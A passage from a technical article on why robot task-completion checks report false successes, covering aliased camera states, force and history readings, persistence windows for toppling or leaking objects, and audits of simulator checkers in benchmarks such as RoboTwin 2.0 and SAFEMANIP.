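The best check reports the more common outcome in each row, so it still makes 15 + 0 = 15 errors in 100 insertions. It accepts all 95 insertions that look seated, of which 15 (15.8%) are false successes, and it catches only a quarter of the failures.

More training on the same images can't lower this number. A neural network trained on correctly labelled pictures can learn at most that an insertion with this appearance succeeds 84% of the time (80 out of 95). Ten times as many pictures would make that estimate more precise, but the network still couldn't identify the 15 bad pegs. Photographing the same insertion repeatedly doesn't help either. Averaging many pictures reduces random noise, which is useful if the two states differ by a fraction of a pixel, but not if they don't differ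 at all in the image.

Someone who minds false successes more than false alarms can make the check stricter. If one false success is as bad as *k* false alarms, the check should reject everything that looks seated once 15*k* exceeds 80, which happens when *k* is above about 5.3. It then rejects all 100 insertions, including the 80 good ones, which makes it useless as a check.

The best verdict also depends on the policy. Suppose a weaker policy seats only 20 pegs out of 100, and three quarters of its 80 failures look seated, as before. Then 20 successes and 60 failures look seated, so the best check rejects any insertion that looks seated. With a policy that seats 95 pegs, the best check accepts these insertions, and only 3.8% of its reported successes are false. A check tuned on one policy's attempts may therefore be wrong more often than necessary on another's, even though the pictures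 of each outcome are the same.

In these examples, the share of failures mistaken for successes stays at three quarters. Guan and colleagues found that this share rose as their policy improved. This may be because training removes obvious failures faster than those that look like successes.

The limit applies to the reading that the check actually uses, which may contain less than the camera recorded. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2007) describes a program that starts by treating all images as the same, so every state is aliased with every other. The program uses the rewards it receives to find groups of images that call for different actions, then adds a visual feature that separates them, and repeats this until the aliasing disappears. This works in their simulated navigation tasks because the images contain the missing information. If a person can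 tell a seated peg from a resting one in the full-resolution picture, a check that shrinks the picture first can probably be improved too, but if no one can, the check needs a different reading.

An additional reading can lower the limit even if it is imperfect. In the example of the 100 insertions, suppose the robot also records whether the force on its arm jumps as the peg reaches the bottom. This happens for 76 of the 80 seated pegs and for three of the 15 that only look seated. The best check now accepts only the pegs that look seated and produced a jump. It accepts three bad pegs and rejects four good ones, so it makes seven errors instead of 15, and 3.8% of its reported successes are false. An additional reading never raises the limit, because the best check can ignore it. A real model may still do worse with more input if it learns to use the wrong parts of it.

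### What joint data and images reveal

Bedi measured how well two kinds of reading separate true successes from false ones. A fixed script controlled a simulated two-armed robot in two tasks, transferring a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. To cause failures, he changed the object's friction at random and also shifted and turned the object slightly (on the scale of 1.5 cm and 15 degrees for the cube, and 0.5 cm and 5 degrees for the peg). A simple rule reported success or failure using only the robot's readings of its own body, and the simulator supplied the true outcome.

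For each task, Bedi collected 500 episodes that the rule had reported as successes. In the transfer task, 238 of these (47.6%) were false successes, mostly because the cube ended up in the wrong place. In the insertion task, 159 (31.8%) were false, all because the peg wasn't seated. He disturbed the scenes on purpose, so these shares don't estimate how often robots in normal use report false successes.

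He then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics about the speeds of the twelve arm joints over the whole episode. The other used three numbers from the final image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and the number of pixels it covered. The table gives their results on 150 episodes per task that he kept out of training. The published rates correspond to 71 failed transfers and 48 failed insertions, and the last column can be calculated from these counts.

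| Task | Reading | False successes caught | True successes wrongly rejected | False share of the episodes still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Joint data | 97.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Transfer | Image | 98.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Insertion | Joint data | 64.6% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| Insertion | Image | 93.8% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

In the transfer task, the joint data were nearly as good as the image. In the insertion task, the detector using joint data missed 17 of the 48 unseated pegs, while the one using three numbers from an image missed three. So a failure that is hard to detect in one kind of data can be easy to detect in another. It is unclear whether the three pegs the second detector missed were indistinguishable from seated pegs in the image, because a detector using the whole image might have caught them.

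Bedi warns against relying on the results for joint data because his simulator adds no noise, so the detector can use differences in joint speed that a real robot's sensors might not register. He compares the two groups of episodes with Cohen's *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In each stretch of 100 time steps, *d* is about 1 for the transfer task and above 1.3 for the insertion task. These are usually considered large effects, but in the first 100 steps of the transfer task the two averages are 0.8598 and 0.8608, a difference of only 0.001. The effect looks large only because the spread within each group is also about 0.001. If a real sensor added noise with a spread of 0.01, *d* would fall to about 0.1, and this measurement would be almost useless.

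The difference is less fragile over the next 100 steps, where the averages are 0.2002 and 0.1929, a gap of nearly 4%. The same noise would leave *d* at about 0.6, so some of the signal might survive on a real robot, but Bedi didn't test this by adding noise. He describes the differences as roughly one part in a thousand, which fits only the earlier stretch.

The scripted controller is another problem because it steers towards the peg's true position, so the arm moves differently when the peg starts in a different place. Some starting positions also make the peg more likely to end up unseated, so the detector may have learned to recognise those positions instead of bad results. The signal in the first 100 steps supports this explanation, since the arm has probably done little more than approach the object by then. The detector's results might change with a learned policy, which would move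 the arm differently.

Bedi attributes the high rate on the transfer task to the load on the arm, which changes when the cube is out of place. He regards these cases as ordinary failures that a loose rule had mislabelled. A harder test, which he leaves for future work, would move the object within the gripper without disturbing the arm. He used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs. A third detector that also received force data did no better than the one with joint data alone.

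### States that only the past can separate

Some tasks finish with the scene exactly as it was at the start. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes several such tasks in AliasBench, a benchmark of twelve simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm moves a red block from one grid to another and then back, so a robot that does nothing leaves the same final scene as one that completes the task. A judge that receives only the last frame can't tell the two attempts apart from any camera angle.

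Lian and colleagues built AliasBench to test how policies choose their next movement, not to test completion checks, but in both cases the same image can fit situations that need different responses. In one task, the robot takes a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and then back to the plate. An image of the gripper holding the bread could come from either half of the task, so the robot can't tell from that image alone where to move next. Four tasks have this there-and-back form. In three, the correct destination depends on where the object came from. In two, the robot passes an object from one hand to the other, and an image taken halfway through doesn't show the direction. The last three require the robot to remember a brief cue, such as a block that flashed.

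To check that the images were ambiguous, they used a vision-language model to convert each one into a list of numbers and found its five most similar images. On average, 49.7% of these came from moments when the robot should have been doing something else. For a task with two equally common next steps, images that gave no information would produce about 50%. A second model gave 51.3%. Both models hardly separated the images, but the pixels may still differ, so some of the ambiguity may come from the models.

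They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task. The table shows average success rates.

| What the policy received | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 9.0 |
| Current image and the last four frames | 10.4 |
| Current image and four frames spread over the last 16 | 28.1 |
| MemoryVLA, a policy with a memory of past observations | 14.9 |
| IntentVLA, with a compressed record of the last 16 frames | 45.8 |

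At 30 frames per second, the last four frames cover about an eighth of a second, which is usually too short to include the event that distinguishes the two outcomes. Spreading four frames over half a second almost tripled the success rate. The content of the frames matters more than their number, and this is probably also true for a video judge that receives a sample of frames from an episode.

MemoryVLA saves space by averaging neighbouring memories that look alike. Lian and colleagues suggest that this may be why it did badly on AliasBench, which consists of moments that look alike but mean different things. A completion check that drops seemingly redundant frames to save computing time could fail for the same reason.

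Lian and colleagues also compared windows of 8, 16 and 24 frames, which averaged 39.9%, 45.8% and 43.7%, and concluded that 16 was best. But these averages aren't comparable, because they weighted every task equally for the 16-frame window, and for the other two they gave equal weight to each of four groups of tasks, which differ in size. Weighting every task equally gives 42.6%, 45.8% and 46.2%, which puts the 24-frame window slightly ahead. More history may therefore help a little more than they report.

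Even IntentVLA failed most of the time, and it succeeded in only 17% of attempts at two-handed tasks. Its history covers only about half a second, and Lian and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on earlier events. A completion check for the red block would need a record that the block had been on the other grid, possibly many seconds earlier. Keeping more history also takes more computing power. IntentVLA makes 7.5 decisions per second, compared with 11.8 for the same model without history. This slowdown matters less for a check that runs once at the end of an attempt than for a policy that steers the arm.

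Past images don't help if the decisive event was invisible when it happened. *HIRE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of forces for such cases, and tests a real robot arm with a force sensor on three tasks. In the first, the robot turns a latch a quarter turn until it hits a mechanical stop. As with the tight and loose bulb, a latch just short of the stop looks almost the same as one that has reached it. In the second, the robot plugs in and then removes an electric-vehicle charging connector. The views before the attempt, after a failed one and after the whole cycle can look alike. In the third, the robot picks up and places a see-through object. Depth cameras measure the object's height badly, so the robot lowers its gripper until it lightly touches something. Afterwards, the picture doesn't show whether the touch has already happened.

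HIRE records three forces and three torques 100 times a second. It keeps 25 of these measurements a second, choosing the one with the largest force in each short interval, because averaging would smooth away a brief contact. A neural network then compresses them into eight vectors, which the policy uses with the images and the instruction. A separate, faster controller takes over while the robot is touching something.

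The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts at the main step of each task. All the policies learned from the same 300 demonstrations per task.

| Policy | See-through object placed | Connector plugged in | Latch turned to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, images only | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| π0.5 with the current force | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| FM-VLA, with a memory of forces | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| RDP, with fast force or touch feedback | 20 | 8 | 13 |
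| Force Policy, with fast force control | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| HIRE | 28 | 27 | 27 |

HIRE combines memory with faster control, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the memory contributes. FM-VLA also has a memory of forces, yet it turned the latch to the stop only five times, fewer than the policy that used images alone. Li, He and colleagues attribute its weakness to the lack of a fast controller.

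They tested the memory separately on moments when the images were ambiguous, using different inputs and measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each possible decision. Adding the current force to the images made little difference, since the force has usually disappeared by the time the robot has to decide. Adding the full record of forces improved accuracy substantially in all three tasks. Shuffling the order of that record reduced accuracy markedly, so the sequence of the forces matters as well as their size.

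The policies without such a record sometimes stopped before the task was physically complete, and sometimes kept working on a latch that had already reached its stop. HIRE has no separate completion check, and Li, He and colleagues didn't measure false successes, but their recordings suggest a way to check the latch using force. Both the mechanical stop and an obstruction on the inner side produce a large peak in force. At the stop, the force acts mostly along the direction of rotation, while at the obstruction it acts mostly towards or away from the pivot. A rule that accepted any large peak would therefore pass some blocked latches, but one that also used the force's direction could reject them.

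### Making the two states respond differently

If earlier observations don't show which state the scene is in, the robot can act on it and watch what happens. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, call this interactive perception. One of their examples is pulling on a door to make sure that it is locked, since a closed door looks the same whether or not it is locked.

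If *f*(*s*, *u*) is the state that follows when the robot performs the action *u* in state *s*, the robot needs an action for which

*h*(*f*(*s*₁, *u*)) ≠ *h*(*f*(*s*₂, *u*)).

Lifting an object to test a grasp is one such action. Another is trying what the task was meant to make possible. For example, switching on the lamp shows whether the bulb makes contact, but not whether it is tight enough to stay in.

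For the peg, the action could be a light upward pull. Lifting a 50 g peg takes about 0.5 newtons. If the bottom of the hole grips a seated peg with 5 newtons, a pull of 2 newtons lifts a resting peg and leaves a seated one in place, with room for some error in the force. In a loose hole with no grip, the same pull would lift both, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

Suppose that in the earlier example the pull lifts 14 of the 15 pegs that only look seated, but also pulls out two of the 80 good ones. The check then accepts 79 insertions, of which one (1.3%) is false, compared with 15.8% without the pull. The two good pegs that came out are real failures caused by the pull, not false alarms, and the robot has to insert them again. The pull also adds a movement to each of the 95 insertions that look seated.

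Another way to check a grasp is to drop the object and compare pictures. The robot lifts its closed gripper out of the camera's view, photographs the bin, opens the gripper over the bin and photographs it again. If something new appears in the second picture, the gripper was holding it. This avoids judging a grasp from a view that the fingers partly cover. It suits robots that practise grasping to collect data, since dropping the object does no harm. It makes no sense for a robot carrying a full cup, and even after dropping a block, the robot has to pick it up again before continuing.

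Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection*, used between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time to make over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. At the end of each attempt, the robot closed its gripper, evaluated the grasp and stored the result as a label, with no human annotation. A neural network then learned to predict from camera images whether a movement would lead to a successful grasp. One of its two input images was taken before the attempt, so the gripper wasn't in view and couldn't hide anything. Each attempt supplied one training example for every time step, all with the same label, so one wrong label would have entered the data several times.

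Kroemer and colleagues describe a similar use for physical tests in general, in which the result of the action serves as the true label for training a vision-only model. A robot could tug at a few thousand pegs during training and then rely on its camera. This would save time if the camera image contains a difference that people haven't noticed. If it doesn't, the model would learn only that 84% of the pegs that look seated are seated. For truly aliased states, the robot has to repeat the physical test, or use a reading other than the image, on every attempt that needs checking.

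Force sensors and touch sensors in the fingertips can show how hard the fingers press on a cup, which neither the picture nor the gripper opening reveals. But they too can give the same value for different states, as the current force reading did in the HIRE experiments once contact had ended.

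## What if the object falls, tips or spills after the check?

The unseated pegs gave the check a misleading reading. In a delayed failure, the reading is correct when the check reports success, and the cup tips over afterwards. A better camera angle doesn't help, because there is nothing wrong to see when the check runs.

Whether the report counts as a false success depends on how long the result was supposed to last. If the cup tips over after one second, the robot never placed it properly. If a cat knocks it down an hour later, the robot did its job. A complete definition of success therefore includes a persistence window, the time *W* for which the result must keep holding. If *G*(*t*) means that the cup is in the right place at time *t*, the attempt succeeds when there is a moment *t*₀ such that

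*G*(*t*) is true for every *t* from *t*₀ to *t*₀ + *W*.

The benchmarks that Song and colleagues studied end an episode at the first state that passes the check. This in effect sets *W* to zero, so even a toppling stack can count as a success. If the recording stops then too, someone who reviews the video later can't see the fall.

### How a correct result goes wrong

Often only the gripper keeps the object in place. A cup held upright on an uneven pile of plates has the correct position, tilt and speed until the fingers open. A tool can stay level with a hook while the robot holds it, even if the hook's tip hasn't gone through the hole in the handle. Watching for longer helps in these cases only if the robot has already let go.

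An object can also stand on its own and still be close to falling. A cup that is 8 cm wide, with its centre of mass 5 cm above its base, has to tilt by almost 39 degrees before it falls if it stands in the middle of a table. If the same cup stands partly over the table's edge, with its centre of mass 1 mm inside the edge, a tilt of 1.1 degrees towards the drop is enough. If its centre of mass is 1 mm outside the edge, the cup falls as soon as the gripper lets go. In an image where each pixel covers 0.8 mm, these last two positions are 2.5 pixels apart.

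Round objects start rolling slowly. On a table that slopes by one degree, a hard, solid ball accelerates at about 0.12 metres per second squared. It moves 1.5 cm in the first half second after its release and 55 cm in the first three seconds. A robot that checks right after the release finds the ball in the right place and hardly moving.

A grasp can also fail after the check. The 300 g cup from the earlier friction example needs a force of 4.9 newtons from each finger when the arm holds it still or lifts it at a steady speed. If the arm accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared, the cup needs 5.9 newtons from each finger. Fingers that press with 5.2 newtons each will therefore hold the cup during a slow test lift but drop it when the arm accelerates at that rate.

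Leaks can take much longer to show. A bottle that leaks a drop every two seconds through a loose cap has lost only one or two drops after three seconds, and these may be hidden under its base. A video judge can detect only spills that are visible before the recording ends.

Finally, the robot may undo its own work. A finger that catches the rim as the gripper withdraws can pull the cup over, so the check has to come after the withdrawal. Later arm movements add to the risk. If each has a 2% chance of knocking over the cup, the chance that it has fallen after ten movements is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A robot that checks each step only once, right after doing it, will not notice that the cup has fallen.

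### How long one has to watch a tipping object

A thin rod that balances on its lower end gives a useful estimate. If the rod has length *L* and leans by a small angle *θ*, gravity turns it further with an acceleration of 3*gθ*/(2*L*). The more it leans, the faster the lean grows. If the rod starts from rest at an angle *θ*₀, the solution is

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ × cosh(*t*/*T*), with *T* = √(2*L*/(3*g*)).

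Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows like an exponential. For a 20 cm rod, *T* is 0.117 seconds. The formula assumes small angles, but up to 30 degrees the error in the time is under a thousandth of a second.

The table gives the time that a rod needs to reach 30 degrees, by which point anyone can see that it is falling.

| Tilt at the start (degrees) | 20 cm rod (seconds) | 80 cm rod (seconds) |
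|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.28 | 2.57 |

A one-second window is long enough to see a 20 cm rod fall if it starts at a tilt of 0.1 degrees, but not if it starts at 0.001 degrees. Each tenfold reduction in the starting tilt adds only 0.27 seconds to the fall, so a slightly longer window is enough for much smaller tilts. The rod would stay standing for three seconds only if it started within less than a billionth of a degree of perfect balance, and any vibration would tilt it more than that. The fall time grows with the square root of the rod's length, so a rod four times as long takes twice as long to fall from the same tilt.

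A check that can detect smaller tilts needs less time. If it can detect a tilt of 2 degrees, it takes 0.97 seconds instead of 1.28 to catch the 20 cm rod that starts at 0.001 degrees.

Real bottles and cups have flat bases, so they follow this formula only when they are nearly balanced on an edge. One whose centre of mass is well inside its base doesn't fall unless something pushes it. Three seconds is therefore long enough to catch a tabletop object that is already toppling, but no observation window can rule out a later push.

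A fallen cup doesn't stand up again, so one picture at the end of the three-second window shows a topple as reliably as a video of the whole window. Continuous video matters for errors that can reverse themselves, such as a lid that springs open and falls shut.

### Slow failures

Leaks don't follow the same pattern. Suppose that in every second a faulty result has the same small chance *r* of showing its fault, whatever has happened before. A window of length *W* then misses a share

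exp(−*rW*)

of the faulty results. If a leak takes 60 seconds on average to become visible, *r* is 1/60 per second, and a three-second window misses exp(−0.05), or 95%, of such leaks. Watching for a full minute still misses 37%. To miss only 5%, the robot has to wait for three minutes.

Waiting to catch slow failures can take more time than it is worth. Suppose 100 attempts all look right at first, but eight objects topple within a second or two and two have this kind of leak. A three-second window catches all eight topples and, on average, 0.1 of the leaks. A one-minute window catches 1.3 of the leaks on average, so the robot would wait another 95 minutes in total to find about one more leak. The extra wait is worthwhile if the bottle contains acid, but probably not if it contains water.

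The formula assumes a constant rate. A suction hook that gradually loses its grip becomes more likely to fail over time, so a short window misses more of these failures than the formula predicts. If the fault has a quicker sign, such as a wet patch on a paper towel under the bottle, the check can use it to raise *r* instead of lengthening *W*.

### Windows in practice

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted a real robot's run as successful only if the goal state stayed visibly stable for at least three seconds after the last corrective movement. They had trained the policies to recover from failed attempts, partly with videos of people correcting similar mistakes. The robot had five minutes and could retry any number of times, as long as it didn't reset the task. A person scored each run from synchronised videos.

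They also defined stability for each task. A brush must be inside its upright tube and must not pop or tilt out during the three seconds. A round disk must lie flush in its groove, with no part resting on the rim. A yellow cube must stay on top of a green one. If it falls off before the stack has been stable for long enough, the robot may stack it again, but moving the green cube from its original position fails the attempt. In the fourth task, the robot sweeps rubbish into a dustpan and pours it into a bin. It may pour only once, and any spill outside the bin is a failure.

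The three-second windows add little time. The main comparison covers seven training mixtures, four tasks and two kinds of starting state, with 20 attempts for each combination. Even if all 1,120 attempts had reached the goal, the windows would have added 56 minutes in total. By the calculation above, three seconds is also long enough for a stack of two small cubes that is already toppling to fall.

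Ge and colleagues don't report how many attempts reached the goal and then lost it within the three seconds, so we can't tell how many false successes the window prevented. The written criteria for the cubes also don't require the gripper to have let go. An evaluator would presumably insist on this, but a program that applied the criteria literally could accept a cube that the robot was holding motionless on top of the other.

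In simulation, a benchmark can measure movement that a viewer would miss. In *UniLM-Nav*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on HomeRobot OVMM, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to find an object in a home, pick it up and place it on the right piece of furniture. The benchmark accepts a placement only if the object's linear and turning speeds stay within set limits for a set time. Some objects looked motionless after the release but failed because they were still moving slightly.

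If an object slides at 2 mm per second and each pixel covers 0.8 mm, it moves less than a tenth of a pixel between frames a thirtieth of a second apart. Over a whole second it moves 2.5 pixels, so a check that compares frames a second apart is much more likely to detect the slide.

It is less clear which verdict is right. If the object was rocking gently and about to come to rest, the benchmark wrongly reported a failure. If it was starting to slide off, a viewer who accepted it would have reported a false success. The speed limits can't distinguish the two cases, but a longer observation would.

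The same analysis shows other ways that placements fail late. Sometimes the robot released the object from too high, so it fell or bounced. In this system, a language model chooses the height of the arm and is instructed to estimate the object's height from its name. An overestimate of 10 cm raises the arm by 5 cm, and an object that drops 5 cm lands at about one metre per second. Such overestimates may explain some of the drops, although the analysis doesn't trace them to a cause. In other cases, the model picked a spot near the edge of the furniture, despite instructions to avoid edges, and the placement was unstable.

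Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the failed episodes in a fifth of the benchmark by hand. Errors in handling the object, which include drops and objects that only looked still, made up 18.1% of the failures. The robot succeeded in 25.4% of all attempts in that fifth, so handling errors occurred in about 13.5% of them. The share in which the object looked still but failed the limits must be smaller, but they don't report it separately. They counted placements near an edge as errors in positioning the robot.

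### A rule for every release

The most detailed treatment of what happens after a release comes from Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*. They built a benchmark that follows a whole simulated episode and records violations of safety rules, whether or not the robot completes its task. The rules cover eight categories, including collisions, unstable grasps and contact between raw and clean food. One of the rules concerns releases:

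□(released → ◇settled).

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever the robot releases an object, the object later settles. The formula is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A check of the final state can't express this rule because it doesn't record when the robot released the object.

An object counts as settled at a given moment if it passes four tests:

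- A piece of furniture, a rack or a container supports it. This doesn't have to be the one that the task names.
- The support suits the object. Food, for example, must not lie on the floor.
- The object moves at less than 0.05 metres per second and turns at less than 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) per second, relative to its support. An apple that lies still in a basket passes even if the robot is carrying the basket.
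- The gripper's surface is more than 1 cm away from the object's surface.

The first and last tests detect when the gripper is holding the object up. A cup held still between two fingers passes the speed test but fails the other two.

A program turns each formula into a small state machine and runs it over the states of the episode, which are recorded 20 times per second. For a release, the machine starts timing when a grasp ends, even if the object slipped out of the gripper. If the object doesn't settle within 100 recorded states, or five seconds, the machine records a violation. The simulator sometimes briefly loses the contact between finger and object, but this doesn't count as a release if the robot has hold of the object again before the two have separated. After a violation, the machine waits for a recovery condition and starts again, so it can count several violations in one episode.

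Huang and colleagues say they stopped at five seconds because the times objects took to settle had no natural gap where they could set a limit, and 22% of the slowest cases never settled before the recording ended. A longer limit would mostly have led to the same verdict later.

The object has to be settled only once within the five seconds and does not have to stay settled, so a slow topple can pass. The 20 cm rod that starts at a tilt of 0.1 degrees stays under the limit of 0.25 radians per second for its first 0.41 seconds. The program also waits for five recorded states of movement before it stops treating an object as stable, which adds up to a quarter of a second. If the fingers are 1 cm clear of the rod by then, the rod meets the rule and still falls. The rod that starts at 0.001 degrees stays under the speed limit for 0.95 seconds, even without the program's delay.

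By the same definition, a cup that tips over during the release and comes to rest on its side on the counter has settled, because none of the four tests checks which way up it is. That is reasonable for a safety rule, which is meant to work alongside the benchmark's own test of success. To work as a completion check, the definition would also have to check the object's position and orientation against the goal, and require the object to stay settled for, say, 60 recorded states in a row.

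The other rules close only some of these gaps. When a robot knocks over a cup that it placed earlier, the collision rule doesn't catch this if the task involves that cup, because the robot is allowed to touch the objects it is supposed to handle. Forbidden contact counts only if it lasts more than a second, so a quick knock with another held object isn't caught either. A second rule covers slipping during a grasp, but it compares each recorded state only with the one before, so an object has to slip at least 3 cm in a twentieth of a second (0.6 metres per second) to violate it. A cup that slides slowly out of the fingers violates a different rule when it drops, because the gripper wasn't opening.

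The rule for spills is that whatever the robot pours or tips out must end up in a suitable container within five seconds. When a tap or coffee machine dispenses a liquid that the simulator doesn't model, the program instead checks that the cup is upright and under the spout, so a cracked cup would pass.

### Violations in successful episodes

Huang and colleagues ran seven policies on 40 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 attempts per task. They divided the number of violations by the number of events that could have led to one, such as a release or the start of a grasp, so that a policy would not look safe just because it hardly touched anything.

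Every policy on both benchmarks committed violations even in successful episodes, at a rate of 0.007 to 0.041 per event, or roughly one violation every 24 to 140 events. In failed episodes the rate was 1.7 to 7 times as high. But in tasks that involve plating and serving food, the rate was higher in successful episodes (about 0.10) than in all episodes together (about 0.06). The paper interprets this as robots reaching the goal through unsafe contact.

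These figures combine all the rules, and the text gives no separate rate of unsettled releases in successful episodes. They show that a benchmark can count an episode as successful despite bad events along the way, but they don't measure how often an object fell after the verdict. Releases are also a small part of the total. On the kitchen tasks, an average episode contained 1.5 to 2.2 release events and 8.3 to 18.8 collision events, although the risk per event was similar for both.

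One comparison suggests that releases improve with training. Three versions of the same policy, GR00T N1.5, differed only in their training data, and their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%. The versions trained on demonstrations of the test tasks released objects about twice as often, and a smaller share of their releases went wrong. But other violations became more frequent, including objects or liquids missing their container, and the overall rate stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 violations per event. A more successful policy may therefore need as much checking as a weaker one.

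To test the monitor, the researchers ran it on demonstrations by people operating the robot. On the kitchen tasks it found violations in 0.73% of the cases where a rule applied, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer looked at all 81 violations in the demonstrations and at 19 cases that the monitor had passed, and agreed with every verdict. This is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms, but much weaker evidence about the violations it misses, because the reviewer checked only 19 passed cases and people demonstrating a task mostly put things down properly. The researchers also varied seven numerical limits, and six had no effect on any verdict, but they did this on the same demonstrations, where borderline releases are probably rare.

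The monitor relies on exact data from the simulator about every contact between surfaces, the position and speed of every object, and the shapes of the gripper and the object. The policy receives none of this data. Huang and colleagues write that a version for real robots would have to estimate these quantities from sensors, and that someone would have to measure how much errors in the estimates affect the accuracy of the verdicts.

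Camera error alone can make a motionless cup appear to exceed the speed limits. If the error in the cup's measured position changes by 5 mm from one picture to the next, at 20 pictures per second, the cup appears to move at 0.1 metres per second, twice the limit. A one-degree change in the orientation error appears as 0.35 radians per second, which is also over the limit. Comparing positions one second apart reduces the apparent speed to 0.005 metres per second, well under the limit, but the check then takes at least a second. The test for support is harder to replace, because a cup touching the plate and a cup half a millimetre above it differ by less than one pixel.

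## Do checks that read the simulator's exact state avoid these errors?

A simulator checker doesn't use a camera, so it avoids errors caused by blocked views or misjudged depth. It can still fail to distinguish two outcomes if the few quantities its rule uses are the same in both. It can also report success just before an object falls. Sometimes the simulator calculates the state wrongly, so even a good rule gives the wrong result.

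Benchmark designers often test a checker with a scripted expert, a program that completes the task using the known positions of the objects. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for robots with two arms, scores a policy on a starting scene only if the expert passes the check there. A pass shows that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. A learned policy may stop halfway or finish by another route, and the test doesn't cover those states because the expert never reaches them.

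### Searching for states that a checker misjudges

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a tool that searches for such states automatically. It works in four stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads the instruction, the checker's code and, if there is one, the scripted expert. It describes what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, using only the code. This separation prevents the checker's conditions from influencing how the model understands the task. In the earlier example of placing an object on a stand, the instruction requires the object to be on the stand, but the checker requires only the open command and a horizontal distance within 3 cm.

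The model then proposes up to four states in which it expects the checker and a person to disagree. For each one it predicts the checker's verdict and names the responsible line of code. For the stand, it proposed that the robot might

- hold the object above the stand and never set it down,
- send the open command while the fingers are still closed,
- set the object down off-centre but within the 3 cm, or
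- push the stand along with the object.

In the third stage, the model writes a short program that builds the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible, and runs the unmodified checker on it. If this doesn't produce the intended state, the model revises the program.

In the fourth stage, a separate vision-language model reviews each case. SimAudit runs the program again and renders the scene from several directions. The reviewer receives these pictures, the instruction and the checker's verdict, but not the code, so the checker's logic can't influence it. It rejects states that exist only because the program put an object in an impossible position, such as floating without support. It also rejects cases in which the checker's verdict is reasonable.

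SimAudit proposed 568 states for 142 tasks in three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa365, and RoboDojo, which has both simulated and real-robot tasks. In 183 cases the checker gave the predicted verdict. The reviewer rejected about two thirds of these, and removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty were false successes and 21 were false alarms.

Two people independently confirmed all 61 defects and found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected states. The list probably contains few mistakes, but it may well be incomplete. The 568 states come to exactly four per task, so the model reached its limit every time and might have found more defects with a higher one. The audit averaged $0.78 and 18 minutes per task, for a total of about $111 in model fees and 43 hours of running time.

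The table sorts the defects by cause.

| What the checker does wrong | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a condition that the instruction requires | 10 | 7 | 0 | False success |
| Reads an indirect signal | 15 | 0 | 1 | 10 false successes, 6 false alarms |
| Adds a condition that the instruction doesn't mention | 5 | 1 | 9 | False alarm |
| Accepts too large a region | 0 | 8 | 2 | False success |
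| Reports success before the scene settles | 1 | 2 | 0 | False success |

In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are false successes. Many of its tasks share placement code that tests only contact and horizontal distance. Fruit lying next to an overturned colander counts as being in it, and an upside-down mug under the spout counts as ready for coffee. RoboDojo's errors are mostly false failures. One of its checkers rejects the digit 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same and the instruction doesn't mention its orientation.

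### A gripped mouse, an unshaken bottle and a toppling stack

The mouse described earlier counted as placed while the gripper held it 21 cm above the stand because RoboTwin's checkers rely on an indirect signal. They read the last command sent to the gripper and treat a value above 0.8 as open. The fingers take time to move, so one simulation step after the command, the value is already above 0.8 while the fingers still hold the mouse. The benchmark ends the episode at that step and records a success.

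The same signal causes false alarms. In another task, an empty cup is on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the checker returns failure as long as the command is 0.7. A policy whose commands stop a little short of fully open can complete the task and still fail the check.

In one task, the robot has to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success as soon as the bottle is 3 cm above the table. A bottle that the robot has shaken and one that it has only lifted can be in exactly the same place, so they are aliased even when the checker reads the bottle's exact position from the simulator. To tell them apart, the checker has to record how the bottle moved.

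In the third case, the robot stacks three blocks with an overhang. The checker compares each block with the one below and finds both offsets within its tolerance, but the offsets add up. If the blocks are 5 cm wide and each sits 2 cm to the right of the one below, the top block balances on the middle one because its centre is 0.5 cm inside the edge. But the top two blocks together have their centre of mass 3 cm to the right of the bottom block's centre, which is 0.5 cm beyond that block's edge, so they fall. In the simulation, the stack was falling within 60 milliseconds and the checker returned failure again, but the benchmark had already recorded a success.

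Some of the false successes may be real successes that the checker reports too early. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker passed an attempt while the gripper still held the object. Song and colleagues kept these ten simulations running with the gripper still commanded to open, and in all ten the object ended in the right place, either dropping a few centimetres onto its target or staying in the hand that was meant to receive it.

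Whether these cases are errors depends on when one judges them. Song and colleagues judge the scene at the time of the verdict and ignore what the robot would have done afterwards, so all ten count as false successes. Someone who looked one second later would probably call them successes. But a policy that is about to let go produces the same record up to the verdict as one that will never let go. A drop of a few centimetres is gentle, but an object that falls 21 cm lands at about 2 metres per second and may bounce off the stand.

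### Repairing the rule

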